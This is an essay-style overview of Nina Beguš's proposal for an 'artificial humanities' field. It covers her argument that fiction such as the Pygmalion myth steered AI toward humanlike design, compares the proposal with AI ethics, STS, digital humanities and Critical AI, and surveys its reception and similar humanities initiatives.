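# Nina Beguš's proposal for "artificial humanities"

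## What Beguš proposes and why

Artificial humanities is a proposed academic field in which scholars of literature, history and philosophy would work with engineers on how people imagine, design and judge artificial intelligence (AI). Nina Beguš, a scholar of comparative literature at the University of California, Berkeley, coined the name and wrote the field's main text. In *Artificial Humanities*, Beguš (2025) argues that old stories about artificial people have drawn builders toward humanlike AI, meaning AI that people conceive, design or judge on the model of a human being. She wants people who study stories, language and ideas to help build AI, so that people can imagine other kinds of machine.

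### From Siri to a book

Beguš traces the idea to 2012, when Siri, the voice-operated assistant on Apple's iPhone, was still new. In the Nautilus interview *Making AI More Human*, she recalls seeing Siri as more than a way to search by voice. She thought it belonged to a new category of product that "tries to feel relational". She also immediately asked why it was a woman, according to the description of a podcast episode, *Nina Beguš* (2026). Siri prompted her to look back at earlier talking machines and the fiction about them.

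In *Nina Begus on artificial humanities, AI archetypes, limiting and productive metaphors* (2026), Beguš tells the podcast host Ross Dawson that she began with the power fiction holds among technologists. She widened the project as engineers told her about their technical problems and she came to think that the humanities had much more to offer them.

Beguš's 2020 doctoral dissertation in comparative literature at Harvard, *Artificial Humanities*, covered more than the later book, including gene editing and other reproductive technologies as well as AI and robots. In it she complained that science and engineering now frame the definition of the human without scientists and engineers knowing it. She proposed that philosophical inquiry into such questions should run alongside the technical work. Her 2024 essay on comparative literature, which she quotes in the book, added that AI results from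 a series of human decisions, that each culture puts different values into it, and that imagination limits it as much as technical difficulty does.

Beguš had an advance contract for *Artificial Humanities* by June 2024, when New Books Network's *AI and the Humanities* featured a conversation with her. The University of Michigan Press published the book in November 2025, free to read online. The press's page for the book lists *Scientific American* articles from October 2023 and May 2024 among the earlier coverage.

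### The definition and the name

Beguš defines artificial humanities as "technologically and scientifically informed knowledge of the humanities" that people use both to think about technologies and to build them. Humanists therefore have to learn enough about how a system works to tell its makers something they can use. She asks for only a basic technical knowledge of AI, combined with philosophy and the study of fiction. Engineers have to involve humanists before the design is finished. The proposal also includes teaching for students of every subject, because technical knowledge alone may soon be out of date.

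Beguš chose the word "artificial" as a nod to artificial intelligence and to technology in general, not to suggest that machines would do the scholarship. She likes that it is related to "art", "artifact" and "artifice". She also likes that the term seems contradictory. People usually contrast the artificial with the natural, but humans are both, since culture, art and tools are part of what the species is. She told Nautilus that artificiality began as a human characteristic and only later came to be contrasted with nature.

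### The argument

Beguš's case starts from the fact that computers can now hold a conversation. They do so using large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. This raises questions that better engineering does not settle, such as whether text without a speaker is language and whether producing it counts as creativity. Beguš thinks the data science of the 2010s suited the quantitative social sciences, whereas systems that talk with people call for the humanities, both in their design and in their use.

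Beguš uses the Turing test to show that the humanities have long worked on these questions. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange typed messages with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it was a person or a machine. René Descartes had set out a similar idea in 1637, arguing that an automaton might utter words when touched but could never arrange words to answer whatever a person said to it. Both men took apt conversation as the sign of a thinking mind. Beguš thinks they were wrong to tie thought so closely to language, and she cites research on patients who have lost nearly all language but can still think in complex ways. Her example draws its history from philosophy and its counter-evidence from neuroscience, so it supports her call for collaboration better than it would support a claim that the humanities can answer such questions alone.

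Beguš next turns to stories, above all the Pygmalion myth. In the best-known version, from the Roman poet Ovid's *Metamorphoses* (8 CE), a sculptor who despises the women around him carves a woman out of ivory and falls in love with her. He prays to Venus, the statue turns to flesh, and the two marry. Ovid doesn't name the statue, but eighteenth-century French writers called her Galatea and let her speak. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's play *Pygmalion*, her first word is "me". Beguš argues that from then on, speech served as proof that an artificial woman had an inner life.

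In George Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion* (1912), the transformation happens entirely through language. Henry Higgins, an expert in phonetics, trains a London flower seller, Eliza Doolittle, to pass as a duchess. On her first outing, she answers a polite question about rain with what sounds like a weather bulletin. After she practices for several more months, high society takes her for a princess. Beguš reads the plot as a Turing test, written nearly four decades before Turing proposed his, because Eliza succeeds if her audience doesn't notice her origins.

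In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, which many regard as the first chatbot. He named it after Shaw's heroine, Eliza Doolittle, because its users could teach it to "speak" better. The program analyzed what a user typed and returned a scripted reply, often the user's own statement turned into a question. Its best-known script parodied a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum wanted to show how shallow this technique was, but some users took the program for a person, and others treated it like a person even though they knew it was a program. Researchers now call this tendency the Eliza effect.

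Beguš thinks that the concepts behind chatbots and virtual assistants have hardly changed since the two Elizas. Apple invited iPhone owners to talk to Siri as they would to a person. Google gave the actress who voiced its assistant a backstory, in which she was a young woman from Colorado who had a degree in art history, liked kayaking, and was the daughter of a librarian and a physicist. That biography was deliberate, but Beguš thinks builders fail to notice where the wish for such a character comes from.

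Beguš varies in how much influence she attributes to the Pygmalion myth. Her introduction first says that AI took its humanlike direction "partly because of our cultural conceptualizations", with fiction adding to the excitement. By the end, she describes the myth as "the ultimate goal" of twentieth-century language technology. The first claim is much easier to defend, and it is enough to support the rest of her argument, because it is worth knowing what stories have left out even if they are only one cause among several.

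Beguš argues that they leave out most of what machines could be. A builder who aims to make a convincing person treats every departure from the human as a defect. She complains that AI cast as an augmented human overshadows work such as predicting protein structures or trying to decode whale communication. Her best illustration compares two writers. The novelist Daniel Kehlmann tried to write with a language model called CTRL, hoping for something like a human partner, and was disappointed. K Allado-McDowell wrote the book *Pharmako-AI* with another model, GPT-3, and looked for what was strange in its language. Beguš attributes the difference to what each writer expected, but they used different models, so the quality of the software may explain some of it.

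Beguš concludes that humanists should take part while engineers are still building. She writes that with AI, making comes before thinking, and critics who arrive afterwards find the decisions already made. She blames both groups. Humanists often lack technical grounding and prefer critique to application, while AI researchers chase benchmarks (standard tests of performance) without seeing the cultural values in them. Her precedent is in-vitro fertilization. Universities were setting up bioethics while doctors were developing the technique, so the humanities could guide medical practice as it took shape. The example shows outsiders arriving in time, but bioethics dealt with what doctors may do to patients. The job of a literary scholar who joins a design team to question how it imagines the machine is less obvious.

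### What humanists would do

Beguš gives the field three roles. The first is to provide room for experiment and slow exploration, which is possible for universities and artists but mostly not for companies. The second is to bring history and ethics into workplaces that always pursue novelty, so that people there can ask how new their product really is. The third is to do hands-on design work with technologists, with mutual respect and room for trial and error.

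Beguš draws on four existing approaches in the humanities: history, the study of concepts, ethics and theory. Ethics and theory need settled definitions before they can start on a problem, and those definitions come from history and the study of concepts. With AI the definitions themselves are in doubt, so she would begin by asking what words such as "intelligence", "creativity" and "language" now mean. She thinks this doubt also partly explains the frustration around AI ethics, the study of harms, biases and duties in the making and use of AI.

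Beguš gave Nautilus concrete examples of the programme's design questions. Is a system meant to be a tool, a teacher, a companion or a co-creator? Which metaphors have its makers built into its voice and interface, and which values are its defaults? She told Dawson that the answers change how people behave, since someone who thinks of AI as a mirror will bounce ideas off it, while someone who thinks of it as a coach or an assistant will use it differently. In the book, she cites experiments by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who found that the way an AI agent is introduced to people affects their interaction with it.

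Siri shows how small such a choice can be. When a user asked about its favourite animal in 2023, the programmed reply was that software doesn't usually get to choose one, followed by a vote for Yorkies and a question back to the user. Beguš notes that the reply disclaims personhood and then continues as a person would. Each of her four approaches could be applied here. A historian would recognize ELIZA's habit of turning the talk back to the user. Someone working on concepts would ask what a preference is when the answer varies from one occasion to the next, as Siri's did. An ethicist would ask whether the disclaimer is enough, and a theorist might ask what sort of relation the exchange sets up. This work requires someone involved in the design who treats the line about Yorkies as a decision, but that person doesn't need a veto over the engineers.

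Her own work so far leans toward the exploratory end. She gave the same story prompts to paid online workers and to OpenAI's models, compared the results, and offers the study as an example of how the humanities can directly affect the making of LLMs. The study could inform developers, but it analyzes the output of finished models, and the hands-on role requires more than analysis.

### Building AI as something nonhuman

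Her main advice to builders is to conceive, build and use AI as a "fundamentally nonhuman agent", even if people perceive it as humanlike. But she also told Nautilus that "we cannot inhibit anthropomorphism", the habit of seeing human traits in nonhuman things. This seems at first to conflict with her advice, and it raises the question of what a nonhuman design would achieve if users will treat the machine as a person whatever its makers do.

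Most of the conflict goes away if the advice is meant for builders and the observation describes users. People may sense a person behind any fluent reply, but a company still decides whether to give its machine a backstory, such as a childhood in Colorado. Beguš also told Dawson that people who engage with a machine as if it were human do not necessarily consider it human. A builder can therefore accept that people respond this way and still choose not to encourage it.

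Beguš describes the Eliza effect as a response to a machine that performs language, and LLMs produce language. Weizenbaum believed that explaining the program would dispel the magic, but the effect persisted after he explained it. Taking away the backstory and the favourite animal may weaken the illusion without ending it, so the demand that people also *use* AI as something nonhuman looks too strong for any system that works by conversation. She seems to recognise this problem, since she welcomes creative tools that do without the usual chatbot exchange.

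The other difficulty is that nobody knows in advance what the alternative looks like. Fiction is her main resource, but writers and filmmakers have mostly failed to imagine it. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), an AI that has outgrown its human lover can explain its new state only through the metaphor of a book whose words drift apart. Alex Garland shot a scene for *Ex Machina* (2014) from the robot's point of view, with human speech reduced to pulses of noise, but cut it because it did not look right. Beguš finds a rare exception in the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, whose supercomputer Golem XIV has no personality that people could recognize and eventually loses interest in them. She also finds hints in real systems, and told Dawson that some speech-generating networks studied at Berkeley encode information in silences, though the researchers do not know what that information is.

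Beguš advises anyone building a new kind of relational machine to build first and describe it along the way, because a description made beforehand would limit the result. This fits poorly with her introduction, where she asks for a philosophy that precedes the creation of AI and regrets that practice now runs ahead of ideas. Perhaps she means that builders should first examine their inherited assumptions and leave the outcome open. That would be sensible, but she does not say so explicitly, and an engineer looking for instructions would struggle to follow both passages.

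When Nautilus asked Beguš whether the dangers of more general AI are a reason to halt its development, she said that halting is not "a real economic and geopolitical possibility" and that her approach is to bring the humanities into the making of the technology. She did not address the options between a halt and business as usual, such as slowing down or refusing to build particular products. Refusing should matter to her, because a humanist who asks whether a system ought to be a companion at all must sometimes be able to conclude that it should not.

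## What it claims to add to existing fields

AI ethicists already ask whether a company should sell an artificial companion, so a new field has to offer something else. Beguš compares her proposal with AI ethics, science and technology studies (STS), digital humanities and Critical AI. She argues that each leaves something out, though people in those fields could often reply that they already do it.

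### AI ethics

Beguš calls AI ethics a "slight exception" to the general absence of the humanities from technology. Ethicists were working at technology companies during the 2010s, but she sees "a lot of frustration" among them, particularly about impact. She attributes this partly to doubt over definitions. For example, a rule about who deserves credit for a text is hard to justify if nobody can agree whether a model creates text or only imitates it. She doesn't want to replace the ethicists, and she writes that ethics belongs in the making of technologies.

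The frustration could have a simpler cause. An ethicist on a company's staff can advise against a product, and the managers can release it anyway. A better definition of creativity would not change that. People who study AI's harms also study the concepts. Emily Bender, for example, published a paper with Alexander Koller in 2020 on meaning and understanding in language technology, and another with Timnit Gebru and colleagues in 2021 on the dangers of large language models. Beguš's bibliography lists both.

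Her main evidence that AI needs something else is a comparison with in-vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body. She used IVF in her dissertation to test her framework on an unrelated technology. She writes that humanists could contribute to IVF at once, and that bioethics gave them a way to guide it. With AI language technologies, she found that people first had to address more basic questions, such as what synthetic language is.

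But IVF also raised basic questions, including what moral status an embryo in a dish has and who the mother is when one woman supplies the egg and another gives birth. Bioethicists worked on the definitions and the rules at the same time. AI ethicists presumably can too, which would remove much of the contrast.

Bioethicists gained influence partly because research ethics committees can refuse permission for a study. An AI ethicist could conclude from this history that AI ethicists need comparable authority over what companies release, which founding another discipline would not give them. The precedent therefore supports giving AI ethicists more authority at least as well as it supports artificial humanities.

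Beguš's field can still contribute to the many design choices that wrong nobody, which AI ethics doesn't cover. A company that builds a writing tool as a chatty partner breaks no ethical rule, and an ethics review would probably pass the tool. The design might still be unimaginative, and someone who knows the history of such characters could say so and suggest another form.

### Science and technology studies

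STS scholars study how science, technology and society shape one another. In 2009 two of them, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, described "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared visions of the future that guide which technologies a society pursues. Beguš notes that their examples were groups able to act, such as policymakers. She argues that fiction is just as influential in AI as these other imaginaries, and complains that discussions of them have left out literary studies.

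Jasanoff did consider fiction, however. Beguš quotes her observation that innovation "often follows on the heels of science fiction", sometimes decades later. Jasanoff also found it odd that many nonfiction accounts of technology still separate the material from the social. Others went further. Beguš reports that the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who helped STS flourish, called in the 1990s for a fusion of the social sciences and literature, with *Frankenstein* among its subjects. She also notes that Donna Haraway, the author of *A Cyborg Manifesto*, often draws on literary theory.

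Beguš would do better to make the narrower complaint that STS scholars mention stories more often than they analyze how the stories work. An STS scholar might record that engineers admired a film about an artificial woman. A literary scholar could add that the woman in the film proves her inner life by speaking, and that writers have used this device since the eighteenth century. That is useful to a designer who has copied the device without noticing.

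STS scholars can reasonably reply that a vision guides what a society builds only if people with money or authority take it up. To show that a story has become an imaginary in Jasanoff and Kim's sense, someone has to trace its influence on funding decisions, product meetings and laws, which closer reading of the story cannot do. Beguš needs this evidence too, because her argument depends on stories having reached the people who build the technology.

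By 2026 Beguš no longer treated STS as an outside field. In her interview with Dawson she listed it first among the humanities fields that can help with AI, before literary studies, film and philosophy. She also works at Berkeley's Center for Science, Technology, Medicine & Society, according to the podcast description *Nina Beguš*. Her later position is more convincing than the one in the book, because the two kinds of scholar need each other's evidence. It also makes artificial humanities look more like a collaboration that STS centres could host than like a separate field.

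Beguš credits earlier literary scholars with connecting fiction and technology. She describes Julie Wosk's *My Fair Ladies* (2015) as one of the rare early books to link Pygmalion stories directly to the development and use of technology, particularly robots, and names Megan Ward's *Seemingly Human* (2018) alongside it. Sherryl Vint argues in her 2021 book on speculative fiction that such fiction introduces new ways of deciding what counts as life, and Beguš compares this with her own claim about fiction and AI.

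Beguš's notes show that Simone Natale and Lawrence Switzky had each already written about the link between Shaw's play and the chatbot ELIZA. Liz Faber had studied virtual assistants together with their fictional counterparts. Beguš goes beyond such comparisons by ending each chapter with suggestions for moving AI away from imitating humans. This practical aim is the newer part of her work, so it most needs testing.

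### Digital humanities

Scholars in the digital humanities apply computing to the study of texts, art and history, for example by tracing a word through thousands of novels. Beguš dates the field to the 1990s and early 2000s, with roots in the 1940s. She says tools have gone "more often than not" from technology to the humanities, and she wants knowledge to go the other way as well. She credits digital humanists with moving beyond the "lone scholar" and working in teams with technical experts, which scholars in her proposed field would also need to do.

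Some humanities researchers were already offering what Beguš asks for. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* aims to contribute the expertise of humanities researchers with long experience of computing, particularly through digital humanities. It first appeared in February 2025, nine months before Beguš's book. Her notes also cite a 2023 dissertation by Peiqi Sui, who uses literary theories of how texts draw on other texts to explain LLMs. Sui calls this a contribution "in the other direction", almost exactly the phrase Beguš uses for her own aim.

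Katherine Elkins, a professor of comparative literature at Kenyon College, also works in both the humanities and AI. The biographical note to her *A(I) University in Ruins* lists her as codirector of the college's KDH Lab and a principal investigator for the US AI Safety Institute.

Using a tool can also teach scholars about it. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes experiments in which scholars used language models to simulate literary production. They chose contemporary fiction in English because models have the richest training data there. They warn that a model's knowledge of earlier periods and of non-Western traditions may be "thin, stereotyped, or absent". The experiments apply computing to literature in the usual way, but the warning could be useful to a developer.

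Beguš can still ask whether any developer acts on such findings. The same question applies to her own experiment comparing human and machine stories, which she published in a humanities and social sciences journal. The experiment used both quantitative and qualitative analysis, and a digital humanist could reasonably call it digital humanities. Her main addition to that field is the demand that its work influence AI research, which digital humanists could adopt without renaming their field.

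### Critical AI

Of the four fields, critical AI is the closest to what Beguš does. It emerged around 2023, primarily among literary scholars, after companies had released LLMs to the public. Rita Raley and Jennifer Rhee, whom Beguš cites for her description of the field, treat AI as a set of technical arrangements and social practices, and also as an idea and an ideology. Beguš says critical AI and artificial humanities have common goals and hopes each will benefit the other. They differ in emphasis. Beguš accepts that conceptual critique is necessary, but also writes that with conversational AI "the time for critique has run out".

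A laboratory project illustrates this. In *What Finnegans Wake Teaches Us About AI*, an interview from Harvard's graduate school of arts and sciences, a researcher describes "artificial babies", pairs of neural networks that learn speech from sound. One network produces sounds and the other evaluates them. The first network never receives the recordings it has to match and improves only through the second's feedback.

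A critic might develop an argument about the machine by asking what the word "babies" encourages people to overlook and who supplied the recordings. A builder with Beguš's interests would use the project to question an assumption about language, and would make a different machine as a result. LLMs start from written text that software has already cut into pieces, whereas these networks start from continuous sound, so the lab can see what a machine learns about speech without the text.

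Critics have reason to keep their distance from AI companies, though. A humanist hired to improve a company's companion app can change its personality, but will find it harder to conclude that the app should not exist. Critics can keep this distance and still understand the technology. Raley and Rhee put data, algorithms and model architecture at the centre of Critical AI, and include the problem of explaining how models reach their outputs.

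Beguš thinks fruitful collaboration between an inventor and a critic is unlikely because their goals, methods and often their worldviews differ. She proposes that they first establish common goals and then experiment together. But many critics dispute the goals themselves, so agreeing on them at the start would mean giving up the argument. Her approach suits cases where both sides already want the product and disagree about its form. Critical AI remains better suited to arguing about whether the product is worth wanting at all.

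Critical AI scholars have also begun to consider languages other than English. Eduardo Ledesma, in *Critical AI Studies and the Foreign Language Disciplines*, takes up a call by Raley and Matthew Kirschenbaum for language departments to change in response to LLMs. Beguš's most specific offer to AI developers also concerns languages other than English.

### Comparative literature and AI's monolingual habits

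Beguš thinks technology critics, including those in STS, work too much in one language. In her 2024 essay *Engaging Comparative Literature in AI Development*, she argues that no humanities field except comparative literature looks at many languages and cultures side by side. The claim is too strong, since translation studies also does this. Her own 2020 study is an example of the work she has in mind. It compares a Silk Road story about a painter and a mechanical maiden, written in the extinct language Tocharian, with the Western tradition.

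She admits that comparatists were slow to apply such skills to technology. Her example is a 2017 report on the state of the discipline, which covered animals and the environment in its section on going beyond the human but put digital technology in a separate section on media.

Beguš's *World Wide Models* (2026), an essay due to appear in *MFS Modern Fiction Studies* in 2027, describes LLMs as staging a cultural encounter that is "massive, automated, and monolingual". "Monolingual" seems an odd word for systems that write in many languages. In *Prompting Comparison*, a talk on world literature and AI, Moira Weigel points out that models have "read" more literature in more languages than any person ever will, but that their capacity for comparison is limited.

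The podcast description of *Nina Beguš* attributes a "structural monolingualism" to tokenization and distinguishes this from simply favouring English. Tokenization is the step in which software cuts text into pieces from a fixed list before a model processes it. Developers usually build the list from the most frequent sequences in their data, so common English words tend to stay whole, while words from languages with less data break into fragments. The software uses the same list for every language, whatever its structure.

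There is better evidence of a related problem with the values that models express. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) cites research showing that models trained mainly on English keep to Western values, particularly American ones, even when they write in other languages. A model can therefore write a language correctly without reflecting the outlook of its speakers.

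Beguš proposes to study AI text through macrostructure, circulation and untranslatability. All three are familiar concerns in the study of world literature:

- **Macrostructure** is the large-scale pattern that no single book reveals, such as the spread of the novel from western Europe. For an LLM, the comparable pattern is the make-up of its training data, including which languages dominate and which hardly appear.
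- **Circulation** is the movement of works beyond the culture that produced them. LLMs now take part in it by translating and summarizing texts for people who may never see the originals. Some of their output goes onto the web, where developers collect data for later models.
- **Untranslatability** covers cases where no single translation can capture everything in the original. *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026), a paper on machine translation, finds such cases in idioms, slang, wordplay, cultural references and grammar.

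The Irish word *cumha* is a good example. The newsletter article *How machine translation flattens cultural nuance* contrasts the translation "grief" with a fuller one, "a deep sorrow felt when far from home", and adds that people often express it in traditional song. If an emigrant sings of *cumha*, "grief" suggests that somebody has died. "Homesickness" conveys the distance from home but sounds milder, and the full explanation would be impossible to sing. A translator could also keep the Irish word and let listeners learn it from the song. The best choice depends on whether the audience wants to sing the song, study it or just follow the story.

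The other two concepts help explain why a model might translate *cumha* as "grief". Developers have far less Irish text than English, so a model's training data contains many more examples of how English speakers write about loss. If websites publish the flattened translation, later models may learn it as the standard equivalent. Adding Irish text to the training data might make the model better at recognizing *cumha*, but someone would still have to decide how to handle the word in the song.

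Researchers in language technology are already working on these problems. The newsletter article describes Marine Carpuat's work on systems that explain an unfamiliar word instead of replacing it. *Translating the Untranslatable* classifies difficult cases and provides a dataset for testing which solutions people prefer for each kind. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) uses Chinese–Japanese translations of the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* and identifies difficulties in the translation task itself, in human judgments of the results and in automatic scoring. Both papers acknowledge that translation scholars had studied the problem long before them. Knowledge from the humanities has therefore reached these engineers, but they credit translation studies and linguistics for it.

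A comparatist could still contribute to the judging. Before anyone can score a translation, someone has to say what it should preserve, and for a passage in a novel that is a literary decision. Comparatists could also help with another problem. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* cites research showing that models hold local cultural knowledge that does not naturally appear in their output, and that steering a model toward a particular culture risks producing stereotypes. A developer who asks for a more Irish song may get a caricature, and a scholar of Irish literature would notice. But comparatists can do this only for languages they read, and AI researchers have given little attention to most of the world's languages.

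## How the proposal has been received

Reviewers have praised Beguš's book *Artificial Humanities* mainly for its literary history and have said less about whether universities need the field it proposes. The University of Michigan Press quotes four academic reviews on its page for the book. Publishers choose such passages to sell copies, so the quotations show what the reviewers liked but little of what they doubted.

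### The reviews

Nana Ariel, of Tel Aviv University, reviewed Beguš's book in *AI & Society* in May 2026. Ariel takes Beguš to argue that literature's relationship with AI is "constitutive", meaning that stories guided the technology's ambition and direction and that fictional patterns still shape today's language models. Ariel calls the book the most sustained and theoretically rigorous account so far of how humanistic knowledge shapes the design of AI. Her praise is for the strong version of the claim about stories, which Beguš makes only some of the time.

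Ariel is more cautious about the discipline. In the passage the press quotes, Ariel calls artificial humanities only "potentially" central and says that scholars of literature, culture and media will have to keep negotiating and conceptualizing it with AI researchers and designers, in dialogue with critical AI studies. Ariel seems to think the field still has to be worked out, and a reader could agree while accepting everything Beguš writes about Pygmalion.

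James E. Dobson, in *Critical AI* (April 2026), writes that the book's "major contribution" is what it draws from a deep archive of cultural representations of AI. Dobson notes that many critics already dispute that machine intelligence is humanlike, but thinks Beguš stands out by arguing that fiction warns of the disappointments and disasters that follow when people confuse machine and human intelligence. A critic could give that warning without joining a design team, but Beguš also hopes fiction will help engineers imagine other kinds of machines.

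Ling Zi, in the journal *Configurations*, describes a rare "mythology-first approach" that treats cultural narratives as "infrastructural determinants of technical design". This claim is at least as strong as Ariel's, since a determinant does more than add to the excitement around a technology. S. Casey recommends the book in *Choice*, a magazine that helps academic librarians decide what to buy. Casey expects humanities scholars wrestling with how to engage with AI to find it "invigorating and hopeful", though those readers need the least persuading that the humanities matter. The press also lists a review in the Argentine newspaper *Clarín*, dated 9 May 2026, but quotes nothing from it.

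The endorsements on the same page divide similarly. The literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles calls the book a "passionate plea" for closer work between humanists and technologists. Bernard Dionysius Geoghegan, a historian of media, thinks it suggests further research in digital humanities, media studies and the history of science and technology, all existing fields. Only Megan Ward, whose earlier work on fiction and AI Beguš credits, writes of "a new subject area", though she also writes of the book's "potential" to unite existing work. The artist Pierre Huyghe, whose work is on the cover, also admires the book. It won the 2025 Artificiality Book Award from the Artificiality Institute, which later interviewed Beguš on its podcast.

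The clearest support for the practical programme comes from a blog, *The One Percent Rule*. Its review of Beguš's book welcomes humanists as collaborators instead of "ornamental critics" and calls the book an argument against intellectual laziness. One reader replied that proof assistants, programs that check mathematical reasoning step by step, are already designed in the way she recommends. The reader had worked through proofs in one called Coq, found that it did not mimic human reasoning, and reasoned more tightly from having to think in its terms. The comment agrees with Beguš but also raises a difficulty for her, because computer scientists developed proof assistants without a literary scholar to steer them away from the Pygmalion ideal of a humanlike creation.

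None of the four academic reviews that the press quotes appeared in an engineering or machine learning journal. This matters more than it would for an ordinary work of literary history, because Beguš's proposal depends on engineers letting humanists into the design process. Praise from other humanists is weak evidence that engineers will do so.

### "Not really"

In a March 2026 interview that Nautilus republished, the writer Nick Hilden asked Beguš whether anyone had pushed back against artificial humanities, since he knew people who held traditional views of the boundary between science and the humanities. "Not really," she answered. She sees a consensus that the sociotechnical approach to AI, which considers the technology together with the people and institutions around it, needs to grow. She also thinks more people now recognize that disciplines are arbitrary divisions that scholars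 created because they were useful, and that they have become less useful for AI. As an example, she mentions a group of scientists she works with who regard technology as a continuation of what life already does with the Earth's energy.

Her answer is consistent with the published praise, but she gave it before the *Critical AI* and *AI & Society* reviews came out. The question was also an easy one, since few people now object in principle to humanists and scientists working together. The harder objections are about whether the work needs a new discipline, who would pay for it, and whether humanists should be helping AI companies at all. The scholars who press the last two most strongly don't mention Beguš, so the lack of opposition she reports may mean that her likeliest opponents haven't yet responded to her proposal.

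### Similar demands under other names

*Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* comes closest to what Beguš wants. In it, Lauren Klein, Meredith Martin and six colleagues complain that people outside the humanities rarely read or cite humanists' work on AI. They want that work to directly affect how developers build generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and other media. They make eight claims, each with a recommendation.

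| Claim | What AI researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Models make words, but people make meaning | Learn theories of meaning beyond those that language technology takes from linguistics |
| AI requires an understanding of culture | Say whether "culture" means a group of people or the works they create |
| AI can never be representative | Stop chasing a representative dataset and document the perspectives in the data |
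| Bigger models are not always better | Ask whether a small model might suit the task, and if so involve experts in the subject |
| Not all training data is equivalent | Consider the data's cultural character as well as its effect on performance |
| Openness is not an easy fix | Ask whose knowledge a model represents, whether one has authority to use it, and whether harm might follow |
| Limited access to computing power enables corporate capture | Recognize one's own role in capitalism and work toward futures that benefit more than the rich |
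| AI universalism creates narrow human subjects | Acknowledge the long history of abstracting people into categories in order to exploit them |

Several of these could change developers' everyday work. For example, a developer might try to fill gaps in training data with more text, perhaps generated by another model. Historians of slavery have worked for decades with records that nobody can complete. Co-author Jessica Marie Johnson borrows the "null value", which marks an empty field in a database, to hold a place for people whose stories historians cannot recover. The paper recommends that AI researchers learn from such methods and warns them not to replace the real with the fabricated.

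The claim about size is harder to accept as a general rule, because the leading general-purpose models have kept improving, but it is more plausible for particular tasks. Ted Underwood, a literary scholar at the University of Illinois, and his collaborators are training a model from scratch on nineteenth-century English alone, to run counterfactual experiments on the past. A larger model also trained on twentieth-century text would be worse for this purpose, even if it were more capable.

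Fiction is central for Beguš but plays almost no part in *Provocations*. She begins with how builders imagine a machine, while Klein, Martin and their colleagues begin with the data, the money and the people whose work or culture a company has taken. They agree with her that humanists should join a project at the start, and that hiring an ethicist is not enough to bring the humanities into a team. They go further on the second point by considering why philosophy is the one humanities discipline with a strong presence at FAccT, the computing conference on fairness and accountability for which they prepared the paper's 2026 version. They suspect that technical researchers favour philosophy because analytic philosophers also like to generalize, which makes their work easier to turn into a technical fix.

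They don't cite Beguš or use her term. They never ask for a new discipline, since they want to protect the departments that already train people to read archives, poems and films.

Some of the same people have since taken the case to a machine learning audience. On 10 July 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul hosted its first workshop on culture and AI. ICML accepted 44 of 247 workshop proposals that year, according to *Princeton's Meredith Martin Co-Organized First-Ever ICML Workshop on Culture and AI* (Center for Digital Humanities at Princeton, 2026). Princeton, Cornell, the Alan Turing Institute and Google DeepMind led the event. The programme in *Culture x AI* (Kommers, Hemment and colleagues, 2026) lists talks by Klein, Underwood, Maria Antoniak (another co-author of *Provocations*) and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. Beguš is not on the programme, but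 Peiqi Sui, whose dissertation she cites, is lead author on the first paper scheduled.

*Evaluating AI as a Cultural Technology @ ICML 2026 Workshop* (2026), from the Center for Digital Humanities at Princeton, complains that people who evaluate the cultural side of AI look mostly for harm, such as bias, misinformation or a departure from human values. It also asks for "a more robust definition of success." In a related criticism, Beguš regrets that builders measure machines only by their likeness to people. But she wants humanists to influence the design of AI, while the workshop concentrates on how to judge the result.

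*Computational hermeneutics* (2026), whose many co-authors include Martin, Underwood and the workshop organizer Drew Hemment, proposes one way to do the judging. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation. The paper describes generative AI systems as "context machines" that have to deal with three facts about meaning: it depends on the situation, several valid readings can coexist, and readings can conflict. It therefore recommends benchmarks that evaluators repeat and revise, that involve people as well as machines, and that measure the cultural context along with the output. For example, whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone depends on who died, who is writing and who will read it, so a test with one correct answer would miss most of what matters. This recommendation gives engineers something more definite than most of Beguš's proposals do, because machine learning researchers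 already organize much of their work around benchmarks.

Lauren Goodlad, a professor of English and comparative literature at Rutgers University, has used the phrase "humanities in the loop" since 2023. It plays on "human in the loop", the engineers' term for a person who supervises an automated system. In the University of California Press interview *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (2026), she explains that by the phrase she means researchers, educators, students and the public should take an active part in shaping their own futures, instead of leaving technology companies to decide what counts as progress. The interview does not mention Beguš or artificial humanities.

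Goodlad's loop extends well beyond a design team. A school that decides against chatbots in its writing classes would be part of it, even though the school builds nothing. She accepts some uses of AI, such as finding patterns in carefully chosen climate or radiology data with the help of experts, and she and the computer scientist Matthew Stone edited a 2024 special issue on language models. But she opposes the push to put generative AI into workplaces and classrooms "first and fast".

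Goodlad and Beguš also disagree about language. Goodlad starts from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, for whom a sign joins a signifier (a sound or written form) to a signified (the concept it stands for). She argues that language models train on the signifiers alone. In her account, people speak or write because they want somebody to know what they mean. She calls this the "desire to say", after the philosopher Jacques Derrida, and argues that models lack it. Beguš writes that "Human language is not just ours anymore". If she is right, scholars have to rethink the concept of language, and designing machine language becomes a worthwhile task for them. The concept can stay roughly as it is if Goodlad is right, and teachers should concentrate on protecting their students' desire to say something. On either view, a company would be wrong to present its chatbot as a person.

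Goodlad also doubts that AI is advancing as quickly as companies say, and she stands by nearly every sentence of the 2024 issue. The models have improved a great deal since then, so this doubt is the weakest part of her case. Her argument about who should decide does not depend on it, and becomes more pressing if the systems work well.

Other humanists propose only to study AI, which they could do without consulting engineers. *The case for humanities-based studies of AI production and effects* brings together emerging scholars from several disciplines and identifies common reasons for making generative AI a main subject of humanities research. One reason is that AI's humanlike output is already entangled with the concepts of the humanities.

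### Whether to work with the companies

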